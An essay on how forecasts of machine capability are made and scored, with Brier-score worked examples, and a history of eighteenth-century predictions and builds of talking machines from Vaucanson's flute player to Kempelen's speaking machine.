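# Past predictions of machine capability: how they were made and how they turned out

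## What a capability forecast claims and how it is scored

A capability forecast is a claim that a machine will or will never be able to do a stated thing, such as speak, play chess, translate or think. People have made such forecasts in print for more than three centuries. In 1738 the engineer Jacques Vaucanson showed Paris a mechanical figure that played a real flute, with bellows for lungs and moving lips and fingers. The abbé Pierre Desfontaines, a journalist who reviewed it, predicted that no machine would ever produce articulate speech. His reason, quoted in *You Are My Friend* (Riskin, 2024), a history of early talking machines, was that nobody could ever know exactly what the larynx, tongue and jaw do when a person talks. About ten years later the philosopher Julien Offray de La Mettrie drew the opposite conclusion from the same flute player. He wrote in *Man a Machine* that a talking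 man would take still more skill to build but was "no longer to be regarded as impossible".

Both men argued from a demonstration, a public showing of a new machine that people take as evidence of what machines will do next. Speaking figures and a chess-playing automaton were later used as evidence in the same way. Other writers argued from principle about what any machine could or could not do, regardless of what had been demonstrated. From the 1950s researchers could cite working programs, and later trends in computing power and test scores. Surveys of AI researchers go back to 1972, and in recent years forecasters have competed in scored contests. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, instead classify predictions by method, from causal models to expert authority.

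### Possibility claims and dated forecasts

Desfontaines and La Mettrie each made a possibility claim, an undated claim that machines can or cannot do something. A dated forecast includes a year or a period, so it can fail when the time runs out. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made one in a 1957 talk when he said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original texts of this and many other early AI predictions.

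What it takes to prove a forecaster right or wrong depends on the form of the claim:

| Claim | What proves it right | What proves it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A machine will never do it | Only a proof of impossibility | One success |
| A machine can do it | One success | Only a proof of impossibility |
| A machine will do it by year X | A success by year X | The end of year X without a success |

Desfontaines held that a speaking machine was impossible, so a working one could have refuted him in any year after 1738, but no amount of waiting could have proved him right. La Mettrie held that such a machine was possible, which no number of failed attempts could refute. Simon set a deadline, so he could be proved wrong just by time passing, and in 1967 he was. A score that counts only misses would rank Simon below La Mettrie, although Simon's forecast gave his audience much more information.

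### Capability, method, use and effect

People who forecast a capability usually also have views on how the machine will work, whether anyone will use it, and what effects it will have. They can be right about one of these points and wrong about another.

Desfontaines reasoned from anatomy, and his conclusion holds only if a machine has to speak the way a throat does. Later in the century C. G. Kratzenstein, a member of the Saint Petersburg Academy of Sciences, made a set of tubes that, according to Acoustics Today (2019), sound like vowels but look nothing like vocal tracts. As late as 1850 the physiologist Claude Bernard wrote in his notebook that the mechanical conditions of the larynx existed only in living organisms. Even if he was right, a machine might still produce speech without reproducing those conditions.

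La Mettrie was right about the capability, since machines now talk, but he had in mind a more elaborate machine of the same kind as the flute player. Designers of artificial speech instead moved from mechanical to electrical methods, a change Riskin dates to the early twentieth century. Simon's chess forecast was wrong about the date. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

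Simon also made the best-known forecast that distinguishes what machines can do from how they will be used. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of any work a man can do. Writers often quote that sentence without the next one, which Muehlhauser restores and which is about economics. Simon expected firms to automate the tasks in which machines had the greatest relative advantage and to leave people the rest, including work in rough, irregular surroundings and face-to-face service. So he did not predict that machines would take every job by 1980, and Muehlhauser doubts that he even meant human-level machine intelligence, roughly a machine that does intellectual work about as well as people do. The technical half of the forecast, which can be checked by testing machines, still failed in 1980. Checking the economic half requires employment figures.

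Claims about effects are often conditional, which makes them even harder to check. Armstrong and Sotala give an example from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 1994 that a human-level AI that was easy to copy and cheap to run would cause mass unemployment. Nobody can check whether unemployment would follow until such an AI exists.

### Resolution criteria

A resolution criterion is the observable test that decides whether a forecast came true. When Muehlhauser tried to measure how well people had predicted events ten or more years ahead, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he found that many old forecasts lack one. Some of his examples are easy to check. A 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 can be compared with census estimates. Others are harder. In 1964, forecasters predicted that automation would advance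 by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a program that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count, or whether a chess program would. Forecasters also predicted in 1964 that a central data store with "wide access" would exist at some point between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

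A vaguely worded forecast can sometimes still be scored, because every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Exact wording does not always make scoring easier. For example, a 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them had figures only for people aged 15 and over.

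Forecasts about thinking machines have the same trouble. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge converses in writing with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Armstrong and Sotala regard this prediction as checkable as it stands, which seems generous, since the result may well depend on how long the conversation lasts and who the judge is. They are more wary of a predicted "Omega point" in 2040, because one has to study the original paper to work out what would count. For such cases, they advise extracting the most reasonable testable version of the prediction. They also warn against the temptation to soften the claims one likes and stretch the ones one dislikes.

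Predicting a test score removes some of this vagueness, but the score also depends on the version of the test, the tools and computing budget the model had, and who or what marked the answers. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, gives an example from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Seven systems had results on both the first version of METR's test and a revised one. On Costa's fitted line, when the horizon doubles on the old version, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. The sample is small, and the uncertainty range for that factor runs from just over 2 to about 2.6. Still, a forecast of a horizon in hours that doesn't name the test version may turn out right on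 one version and wrong on the other. Costa recommends that forecasters state the version, the exact model, its computing budget and a scoring method fixed in advance.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A resolution criterion settles whether a prediction came true, but judging the forecaster also requires knowing how confident they were. Muehlhauser points out that if half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they claimed 50% confidence and a poor one if they claimed 90%. In the long-range exercises he examined, forecasters mostly gave no numerical probabilities. Some used words such as "likely" and "possibly", which can mean very different degrees of confidence.

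Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of a hundred events, about eighty of them happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Good calibration alone is little evidence of skill, because anyone can achieve it by giving 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin.

The Brier score grades each probability against what happened. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau, where the grading of weather forecasts had been a matter of dispute for more than half a century. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out the calculation. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the questions:

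Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, o the outcome and N the number of questions. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. The first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. Had it not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36. The squaring makes a confident miss expensive. But one event cannot show which of them judged better, because unlikely things do sometimes happen. So let both repeat their numbers on ten events of the same kind:

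| Events that happen, out of ten | Score for saying 10% each time | Score for saying 60% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Each forecaster scores better in the row where the stated probability matches how often the events happened. A third forecaster who could tell which events were more likely would score better than either. In the first row, for example, forecasting 90% for the one event that happened and 10% for each of the other nine would give a score of 0.01.

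If an event's real chance is p and the forecaster says f, the score averages (f − p)² + p(1 − p) in the long run. The first term is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper. The second term depends only on the question. It is largest when the event has a 50% chance and close to zero when the event is almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. This is why the 60% forecaster scores 0.24 in the second row despite perfect calibration, while the 10% forecaster scores 0.09 in the first.

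Brier scores from different sets of questions therefore can't be compared directly. Muehlhauser notes that people who forecast sports or the weather may score better than people who forecast new social movements simply because they have more data. He suggests putting the same questions to a simple method, such as a poll of educated people or a straight-line continuation of the past trend, and checking whether the forecasters beat it. Nobody did this at the time for most old forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political forecasts over many years, at least wrote his questions with fixed sets of answers, so he knew how often a random guess would be right.

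If a forecaster gives more than one deadline, the score can also separate a good judgement about a capability from a bad one about its date. Someone in 1957 who gave a computer a 90% chance of beating the world chess champion by 1967 and a 99% chance of doing so by 2000 would score 0.81 on the first forecast and 0.0001 on the second. With only the 1967 deadline, the score would be the same whether the forecast missed by one year or by thirty.

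### Why the surviving record misleads

The old forecasts that people still quote are not typical of all those that people made, and this selection effect makes a score based on them unfair. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later said in an interview that the quotation was made up. Muehlhauser lists other reasons to distrust the article, which gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. It is now hard to establish what Minsky expected in 1970. People have kept citing the article anyway, and Armstrong and Sotala use it on their first page as their example of a claim that AI was just around the corner.

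Cautious remarks from those years are much less famous. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military value before 1980. He estimated that this left about fifteen years in which people and computers would do such work together, but added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. Most early AI publications contain nothing about timing. Muehlhauser thinks most early researchers may have doubted rapid progress but had less reason than optimists to write about it. Later authors have chosen a few of the surviving predictions to support their own views of long-range forecasting, with believers listing some that look prescient and skeptics some that failed badly.

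Timing also distorts the record, even when nobody selects which forecasts to count. Armstrong and Sotala worked from a database of 257 AI predictions, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. By 2012, fifteen of those dates had passed without such a machine, so those forecasts had failed, while the other eighty dates were still in the future. It was therefore correct to say in 2012 that every prediction of human-level AI that had come due was wrong, but this would have been just as correct if most of the remaining eighty were going to prove accurate. No claim that such a machine would never exist had failed, because only building one could disprove it. Until a capability arrives, only forecasts that were too optimistic can be counted as misses. Once it arrives, every "never" fails, and so does every forecast that set the date too late, though people seem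 less inclined to go back and look for those.

Scoring a set of forecasts before all the questions have been resolved can give too much weight to events that happened quickly. If a question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, a yes can come early, but a no has to wait for the deadline. Open Philanthropy (2023) checked a batch of AI forecasts that it had commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions looked between six months and more than six years ahead, and by June 2023 only 69 of the 111 had a clear answer. Some questions in Tetlock's study looked 25 years ahead, and the last of their deadlines fall in 2026. None of these had come due when he published his results in 2005, and what he called long-term accuracy was mostly accuracy at three to five years.

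## Forecasts of artificial speech after the mechanical flute player of 1738

Desfontaines and La Mettrie joined an argument about talking machines that was already more than a century old when Vaucanson's flute player went on show. Earlier writers had only legends and sketches to argue over, because nobody had a machine that came close to talking.

### Talking heads before 1738

The best-known legend concerned Albert the Great, a thirteenth-century friar and philosopher. In a version that Riskin traces to a fifteenth-century commentator, Albert spent thirty years building a metal man, which answered his hardest questions until Albert's student Thomas Aquinas, tired of its chatter, smashed it. Gabriel Naudé, a French physician and librarian, rejected the story in 1625. He wrote that a statue cannot talk because it has no "muscles, lungs, epiglottis" or anything else that a voice needs. He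 thought Albert had probably built some sort of automaton, but that it could only have murmured, like the Egyptian statue of Memnon. The sun supposedly heated the air inside that statue and drove it out through little pipes.

Naudé showed at most that a statue without speech organs cannot speak, and a builder could answer him by adding the organs. Martín del Río, a Spanish writer on magic and a contemporary of Cervantes, had set stricter requirements. He thought an inanimate thing would need life, breath, well-coordinated organs and some power of reasoning to produce a voice and give answers. A mechanic might hope to supply the breath and the organs, but these would not give the machine the power to reason.

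Between 1636 and 1673 three authors proposed different ways of making a machine talk. The French scholar Marin Mersenne explained in 1636 how to build organ pipes that would pronounce vowels, consonants and whole utterances. Ramsay, in *Mechanical Speech Synthesis in Early Talking Automata*, says Mersenne was the first to understand clearly that the shape of the vocal tract gives speech its timbre. A reed vibrating at the end of a tube of the right shape should therefore produce the right sound.

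In 1648 John Wilkins, later the first secretary of the Royal Society of London, proposed a speaking statue that would use non-vocal noises, such as trembling water for L, the quenching of something hot for Z and the sound of strings for Ng. This was a plan for synthesis of speech, which makes the sounds by any means, rather than simulation, which makes them by copying the throat, tongue and mouth. Wilkins matched one noise to each letter, but a row of such noises would not come close to a spoken word, because in speech each sound runs into the next. He did own a talking statue when the diarist John Evelyn visited him in Oxford in 1654, but its voice came from someone speaking into a long concealed pipe.

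Athanasius Kircher wanted to copy the organs of speech. He wrote in 1673 that some people dismissed the old talking statues as invented, fraudulent or the devil's work, while many others believed that a statue with a throat, a tongue and the other speech organs would speak when wind blew through it. He included a sketch of such a statue. His student Gaspar Schott mentioned that Kircher was building a statue for Queen Christina of Sweden that would answer questions. But by Ramsay's account nobody carried out Mersenne's plan until 1780, and before 1738 people who believed in speaking machines had little evidence except designs.

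### How the flute player worked

Vaucanson first showed his mechanical flute player on 3 February 1738 at the Saint-Germain fair. After eight days he moved it to a mansion in central Paris, where about seventy-five people a day each paid roughly a week's wages to see it.

The article *Androides* in the 1778 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* describes how nine pairs of bellows supplied the mechanical flute player with air. Clockwork opened and closed them in succession. A four-pound weight pressed on each of three pairs, a two-pound weight pressed on each of another three, and the last three had no weight, which gave the figure air at three pressures. Three pipes took the air to small reservoirs in the figure's trunk. From there it went up a single throat to the mouth, where a movable tongue let it through or cut it off.

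Clockwork also turned a steel cylinder covered in pegs. As it turned, the pegs pressed down one end of a lever, and the other end rose and moved a part of the figure. Of the fifteen levers, seven worked the fingers, which opened and closed the holes of the flute. Three controlled the valves of the air reservoirs and so the strength of the breath. Four worked the lips, which could open, narrow, draw back and push forward, and one moved the tongue.

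An ordinary cylinder would repeat the same music at every turn, because the same pegs would strike the same levers. Vaucanson put a screw with twelve threads on the end of the axle and let a fixed steel pivot rest between the threads, so that each turn pushed the cylinder sideways by about three millimetres. A peg that had moved a lever on one turn then missed it on the next, and a different set of pegs moved the levers. To find out where the pegs should go, Vaucanson recorded a human performance. A flutist played the tune while a second person beat time on the rotating cylinder with a sharp stylus.

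Craftsmen had been making mechanical musicians for centuries. The Linda Hall Library's *Jacques de Vaucanson* describes these as music boxes with attached figures that only appeared to play. They showed that clockwork could make music, but not whether a machine could do what a musician does. Some of Vaucanson's visitors suspected that his flute player was also a music box with a figure attached. According to a eulogy in the Académie des sciences' *Histoire de l'Académie Royale des Sciences*, they took it for a serinette, a small barrel organ for teaching tunes to caged birds, and thought the finger movements were there to fool them.

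The Academy examined the machine and found that its mechanism carried out the same operations as a real flute player. This account comes from a eulogy and may be flattering, but Riskin mentions a report that visitors could check for themselves by bringing their own flutes, which the figure would also play. If the music had come from a hidden organ, changing the flute would not have changed the sound.

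### The forecasts and their reasons

Some of the forecasts about artificial speech came before the flute player and some after it:

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1700 | Denys Dodart, physician to Louis XIV | Nobody can imitate the voice by art | The voice comes from constrictions of the glottis, the opening between the vocal folds |
| About 1700 | Bernard de Fontenelle, secretary of the Academy of Sciences | Imitation of the voice is out of reach | No wind instrument works by varying a single opening, and nature has materials that people lack |
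| 1738 | Pierre Desfontaines, journalist | No machine will ever produce articulate speech | Nobody can know exactly what the speech organs do |
| 1744 | Claude-Nicolas Le Cat, surgeon | An artificial man will speak | Speech is one of the operations of a living body, and he planned to reproduce them all |
| 1747 | Julien Offray de La Mettrie, philosopher | A talking machine is no longer impossible | It would take more skill than the flute player, as the flute player took more than a mechanical duck |
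| 1761 | Leonhard Euler, mathematician | Machines may pronounce vowels, then words, then speeches | The builder has only to follow nature |
| 1770s | Antoine Court de Gébelin, philosopher | The movements that make speech occur only in living bodies | The trembling of the glottis and the shocks of its muscles need living tissue |

None of these seven men gave a date, so they predicted only whether artificial speech was possible. The flute player did not settle that question, since Court de Gébelin was still arguing from the softness of living tissue more than thirty years later.

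The sceptics' reasons differ in quality. Dodart's depended on a theory of the voice that other anatomists soon disputed. He treated the glottis as a wind instrument, in which air flows over the edges of a hole. In 1741 Antoine Ferrein claimed instead that the vocal cords vibrate like strings, with air from the lungs as the bow. No wind instrument worked the way Dodart thought the glottis did, but this hardly mattered if Ferrein was right. In a 1745 pamphlet, *Lettre à M. D*, the writer was dismayed to hear that Dodart's views, which he had adopted out of veneration for him, were errors.

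Fontenelle's point about materials was better, because craftsmen of the time had little that resembled living tissue. The Academy's eulogy of Vaucanson describes his secret project for an automaton that would show the circulation of the blood through a complete system of rubber vessels. He thought the work had to be done in a country that produced rubber, so a skilled anatomist was to go to Guiana and supervise it. The king ordered the voyage, but the delays discouraged Vaucanson and he dropped the idea. The shortage was real, but it was of one substance, which people could find and learn to work. Fontenelle had made a much broader claim, that nature can use its materials in ways "we are not at all permitted to know".

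Desfontaines based his forecast on how little people knew about the body. In the same review he praised the flute player and said that knowledge of anatomy had doubtless guided its maker, so he was consistent in assuming that a machine can copy only what its builder understands. He was partly right about the state of knowledge. An anatomy book of 1745 accurately labelled the vocal folds, tongue, palate and lips, as Ramsay points out, but anatomists still disagreed about how these parts produced a voice.

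The weak point in Desfontaines's prediction is the word "never", and Vaucanson's next mechanical musician was evidence against it. In the winter after the flute player's debut, Vaucanson added a figure that played a three-holed pipe with one hand and a drum with the other. With so few holes, the notes depended almost entirely on breath and tongue. Vaucanson had assumed that each note needed one finger position and one blowing pressure, but he found that the pressure also depended on the note before. A D needed more pressure after an E than after a C. Human pipers made this adjustment without knowing it, so they could not have told him about it. He learned it by trying to build a copy of their skill, a way of finding things out that Desfontaines had not allowed for.

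### La Mettrie's argument

La Mettrie's remark about a talking man takes up part of one sentence in *Man a Machine*, a book that sets out to prove that human beings are machines. The argument around it runs as follows:

1. Animals and people are made of the same kind of organised matter. They differ in how it is arranged, and a human being has "a few more wheels, a few more springs" than the most perfect animal.
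2. Clocks differ in the same way. A planetary clock by Christiaan Huygens needs more wheels and springs than a watch that only marks the hours.
3. Vaucanson needed more skill to make his flute player than to make his duck, a mechanical bird that appeared to eat and digest grain.
4. A talking man would have needed still more skill, but nobody should now regard it as impossible, especially for "another Prometheus".
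5. In the same way, nature needed more elaborate art to make a human being, a machine that can keep going for a century.

La Mettrie uses the talking man as an illustration in an argument about people, which may be why he doesn't say how the machine would work or how much more skill it would take. His mention of Prometheus suggests that he expected it to need an exceptional builder. Voltaire had compared Vaucanson to Prometheus, as Landes notes in *Vaucanson's Automata as Devices of Enlightenment*.

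The argument depends mostly on its first step, which places the duck, the flute player and the talking man on one scale of difficulty, so that enough skill will get a builder from one to the next. But building the first two cannot show that the third lies on the same scale. A century earlier, René Descartes had accepted that animals were machines and still denied that any machine could use language as people do, so he would have stopped at the fourth step however good the flute player was. La Mettrie believed in a single scale for other reasons. Gunderson (1964) notes in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines* that the same book discusses teaching an ape to speak.

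The duck is also a poor basis for a forecast. The Academy's eulogy says that grain was ground in its stomach and passed into its intestines, and adds that Vaucanson was not to blame if doctors had guessed wrongly about digestion or if nature did it by other means. A machine that looks as if it digests may therefore show little about digestion. The flute player was much better evidence because it produced real flute music. La Mettrie treated the two alike. Elsewhere in the book, discussing polyps, small water animals that regrow when cut up, he warned against drawing general conclusions even from all the known experiments.

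His conclusion was modest, though, and the flute player gave it some support. Before 1738, people had thought the flute player itself was a mad idea. One of Vaucanson's uncles was so sure of this that he threatened to obtain a royal order to remove his nephew from Paris. After 1738, anyone who had agreed with the uncle had reason to be less confident that other machines were impossible.

### Le Cat's plan and Euler's letter

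Le Cat went further than La Mettrie by announcing that he would build such a machine. In 1739 he published a description, now lost, of an automaton that would show circulation, respiration and secretion. Riskin found no clear record of what became of that project. In 1744 he read a memoir to a large crowd in Rouen about an artificial man with a heart, lungs, liver and bladder, whose operations would include digestion, bleeding and "even speech and the articulation of words". The Great Ideas (2022) reports that he meant it for surgical demonstrations and experiments, which explains why he wanted to copy the whole body, but this made speech only one of many functions he had to reproduce. He presented a plan to his audience, whereas Vaucanson had demonstrated a working machine.

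Euler thought about speech as a problem in physics. In a letter to the scientist Johann Heinrich Lambert on 18 August 1761, reproduced in Schappacher's *Remarques sur [Lagrange,] Euler et Lambert* (2007), he wrote that theorists of sound had so far dealt only with pitch. He noted that *a* and *e* sound different even when a voice sings them at exactly the same pitch, and he did not know whether anyone had tried to find out how the motion of the air differed.

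He then asked whether people could make machines that pronounced the vowels distinctly. Consonants might come next, and eventually whole words and even speeches. He thought this would be excellent for preachers whose voices were too weak or unpleasant. In his view, the builder would only have to follow the way the body produces language, and the work would teach people about organs they had neglected too much.

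Euler had written about the subject to a German princess two months earlier. The quotation site Quotewise attributes to him, without naming a letter, the remark that a machine for all the sounds of speech would be an important discovery and did not seem impossible. In the letter to Lambert, he is more tentative than La Mettrie, qualifying the consonants with "perhaps", but also much more specific. He puts the capabilities in order, starts with one that a listener could easily check, and identifies what nobody understood. Even a failure at the vowels would have taught him something. Schappacher reads the proposal as a research method, in which Euler hoped to learn about vowels by building a machine because there was no mathematical theory of them.

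Euler thought a machine could imitate speech but not the eye. In other letters to the princess he wrote that the eye infinitely surpasses every machine that human skill can produce. Even a craftsman with the greatest possible human insight, who could shape matter at will, would fall infinitely short of it. This is close to what Fontenelle had said about the voice, except that Euler thought better materials would not help. In the passages that Schappacher quotes, Euler does not explain why he treated the two organs differently. One difference is that for speech he wanted a particular result, sounds that a listener could recognise, whereas for the eye he compared the whole structure with a copy.

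Some readers found the preaching machine funny. The physicist and satirist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg wrote in 1780 that it was an excellent idea, if only one could produce words as one produces musical notes. Schappacher is sure he was being ironic, but Lichtenberg fairly described the problem.

### From flute to speech

The flute player showed that a machine could move fingers, lips, tongue and breath in the right order and at the right moments throughout a tune. Speech needs that kind of control too, and Ramsay thinks it was the main thing missing. By his account, people could already have used bellows for the lungs, a reed or membrane for the vocal folds, and organ pipes for the mouth and nose. He credits Vaucanson with supplying the control mechanism and the confidence that a speaking machine could be built. Some of Vaucanson's contemporaries saw that a pinned cylinder could be used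 for speech.

However, Vaucanson's figure played an ordinary flute. Instrument makers had already worked out the shape of the tube and where the holes should go, so he only had to build the player. Someone building a speaking machine also has to build the instrument, which must keep changing shape. Ramsay says that by the middle of the century the open question was how to "play" the vocal instrument, but this seems to overstate how much the builders knew about the instrument itself. Euler could not say in 1761 what made one vowel different from another. Almost twenty years later, Kratzenstein had to find the shapes of his vowel tubes by trial and error.

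A speaker's movements were also harder to record than a flutist's. Anyone can watch a flutist's fingers, and a stylus can mark the beat, but most of the tongue's movements are hidden. In July 1762 Lambert told Euler that people could still pronounce the vowels fairly distinctly with a piece of wood between their teeth, or with their teeth shut, and he concluded that the tongue mainly forms them. He also observed that a singer can hold the vowel *a* through every note without moving the lips or teeth, so pitch must depend on the throat. These experiments were sensible, but they did not come close to producing a list of positions that someone could turn into pegs on a cylinder. Euler later drew up a comparison of vowels in several languages, which *The Missing Meditatio* describes as an early version of the modern phonetic vowel chart.

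A machine that pronounced words perfectly would still need a way to choose them. The flute player's pegs fixed its tunes in advance, and a cylinder could fix a sermon in the same way, which was all that Euler's preachers needed. Albert's metal man, however, was supposed to answer questions. La Mettrie's French word for his machine, *parleur*, means "talker" and could describe either kind of machine. Riskin observes that people on both sides in the mid-eighteenth century treated speech as a bodily function like breathing or digestion and did not explicitly separate the physical part from the reasoning part. The flute player was evidence about the physical part only, because none of its tunes depended on what a listener had just said.

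Both sides also assumed that a speaking machine would need copies of the speech organs, so they gave great weight to the softness of a living throat and to a figure with moving lips. These matter much less to someone who, like Wilkins, would make the sounds in some other way. Euler began with the same assumption as the two sides, but by December 1762 he was suggesting to Lambert that the difference between vowels probably came from the size and shape of the mass of air first set moving, and from how enclosed or open it was. If so, a builder could use any material and any arrangement of parts that gave the air the right shape.

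## The speaking machines that were built and how the speech forecasts turned out

Between 1771 and 1791, four men reported machines that produced vowels, words or sentences, so the claim that nobody could ever build a speaking machine had failed by the end of the century. It is harder to judge how well the machines spoke, because no recordings exist, some of the testimony comes from the builders, and outside listeners disagreed.

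### Darwin, Mical and Kratzenstein

Erasmus Darwin, an English poet and naturalist and Charles Darwin's grandfather, reported in 1771 that he had made a wooden mouth with lips of soft leather. His is the only eyewitness account of it. A valve at the back served as the nostrils, and a silk ribbon stretched between two pieces of smooth, slightly hollowed wood served as the larynx. Riskin quotes his claim that the mouth said "mama, papa, map and pam" in a very plaintive tone. All four words use only the vowel *a* and the consonants *m* and *p*, which people make with their lips, so the mouth didn't need a tongue.

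The abbé Mical, a French cleric, tried to make machines speak whole sentences. He built two heads that recited a dialogue praising Louis XVI for giving peace to Europe. A bellows filled a chest with air, and valves let the air out through ducts into several cavities, where it became sound. A rotating cylinder moved levers that opened the valves and changed the shape of the cavities. As in Vaucanson's flute player, the cylinder fixed the performance in advance, so the heads could recite only that dialogue.

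The Academy of Sciences appointed a committee that included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and the anatomist Félix Vicq d'Azyr. In the part of their report that Liénard translates in *From Speaking Machines to Speech Synthesis*, they found that parts of the sentences were unclear, the voice differed greatly from a human one, the sounds did not join precisely, and several consonants needed more work. They approved the heads anyway, according to Riskin because Mical had imitated nature. Arnaud (2022), in *Speaking Machines, the Trial of Articulation, and Deaf Education in Modern France*, quotes a flyer that repeated the Academy's praise, left out its criticisms, and announced the solution to a problem people had thought unsolvable.

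A Paris chronicler complained that the heads mumbled and swallowed letters, but granted that they had the gift of speech. Riskin identifies him as Louis Petit de Bachaumont, but Bachaumont had died in 1771, and Arnaud attributes the remark about the gift of speech to Moufle d'Angerville, one of the writers who continued Bachaumont's chronicle.

Historians also disagree about Mical's dates. Riskin says he presented the pair of heads to the Academy in 1778. Arnaud and Liénard both say that he had built only one head by 1778, that he destroyed it, and that the pair came before the Academy in 1783. Ramsay, in Acoustics Today (2019), says he exhibited first one head and then two between 1776 and 1785. The later date is more convincing, because Arnaud cites letters of August 1783 from the Academy's archive. The dialogue also fits 1783 better, since France went to war with Britain in 1778 and made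 peace in 1783.

Several writers predicted what better talking heads would do. The essayist Antoine de Rivarol thought such machines would preserve the pronunciation of languages for centuries, and compared them to Gutenberg's printing press. In 1785 Jean-Baptiste Montmignon wrote that they would soon pronounce every sound distinctly and in different kinds of voice. He also imagined a keyboard that deaf people could use to speak, with fourteen "elementary voices" and twenty-two articulations to cover all of French. An anonymous count wrote in the *Journal de Paris* in 1784 that spectators had quickly become impatient and, after hearing four phrases, wanted every word in the dictionary.

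Meanwhile, the Saint Petersburg Academy had held a prize competition on the vowels, at Euler's suggestion. Entrants had to explain what makes *a*, *e*, *i*, *o* and *u* different and build an instrument to pronounce them, like the vox humana, a set of organ pipes that imitates the voice. C. G. Kratzenstein won in 1780 with five tubes of metal and wood. A vibrating reed supplied the sound for four of them, and for *i* the air went straight into the tube. The tubes could produce isolated vowels but not words.

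Liénard says that the inner volumes and openings of Kratzenstein's tubes corresponded to those of a mouth saying each vowel. The tubes do not look like vocal tracts, as Ramsay notes in *Early Talking Automata*, so Kratzenstein may have begun with the mouth and then adjusted the shapes by ear. If so, he made vowels without copying the organs that normally produce them, although few people drew that conclusion at the time.

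### Kempelen's discovery that separate sounds do not make words

Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian engineer at the imperial court in Vienna, began his speech experiments in 1769, the same year he built his chess-playing automaton. In *Mechanismus der menschlichen Sprache*, his 1791 book on the mechanism of human speech, he admits that he did not set out to make a speaking machine and hoped at most to imitate a few vowels. He did not dare to think about consonants, and he believed joining them to vowels was completely impossible.

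His first apparatus consisted of a kitchen bellows, a reed from a bagpipe and the funnel-shaped end of an oboe. He covered the funnel with his left hand and moved his fingers while he pumped. Quick movements gave a variety of vowels. The next morning his wife and children came running because they thought someone was praying aloud in a language they could not identify. But when he held his hand still in any position, he heard only *a*. He concluded that people recognise speech sounds mainly by their relation to the sounds around them, and compared this to a keyboard tuned a whole tone too low, on which a listener cannot identify a note played alone but can easily place it within a short run.

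He then bought an unfinished organ with thirteen reed pipes. He assumed that the difference between vowels had a lot to do with pitch, so he expected to find all five among the thirteen, but every pipe gave an *a*. Euler had already told Lambert in 1761 that two vowels sound different at the same pitch, but he had done so in a letter. After months of failure, Kempelen fitted the pipes with hinged wooden jaws, which gave him *a*, *o*, *u* and an indistinct *e*. It took him until the second year to add *p*, *m* and *l*.

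He now had a separate pipe and key for each sound, and should have been able to play words such as *papa*, *lama* and *aula* by pressing the keys in order. Three things went wrong:

- If he left a gap between two keys, *papa* came out as "P-a-p-a", and if he left no gap, both sounds were heard at once.
- Air rushed into each pipe as its valve opened and added something like a weak *k*, so that *aula* sounded roughly like "ka-ku-kl-ka".
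- A puff of air followed every *p*, which turned *papa* into "Ph-a-ph-a".

A person says *pa* with one stream of air and one mouth. As the lips part, the mouth changes shape continuously, and the sound changes with it. Two separate pipes have no intermediate shapes, so a player can only stop one and start the other. Kempelen decided that he had to follow nature and use one glottis and one mouth, so he abandoned almost two years' work. He wrote that by the end he had thrown away so much machinery that a strong horse could hardly have pulled it.

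Mical probably had the same problem. Liénard infers from the Academy's description that each of Mical's cavities had its own reed, which would explain the poor joins. Ramsay likewise blames the unnatural sound partly on switching between separate mechanisms.

In Kempelen's final machine, the operator pressed a bellows with the right elbow and drove air past a single ivory reed into a rubber funnel. The operator shaped the vowels by holding the left hand over the funnel. The fingers of the right hand covered two small nostrils, opened them for *m* and *n*, and worked levers for *s*, *sh* and *r*. For *r*, a wire dropped onto the vibrating reed and rattled. The machine had no tongue, teeth or lips, so it could not properly make *d*, *g*, *k* or *t*. Kempelen instructed operators to use much the same movement for these as for *b*, and to practice the timing and pressure. Listeners must have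 worked out the intended consonant from the rest of the word. Liénard points out that people do this all the time with badly pronounced speech.

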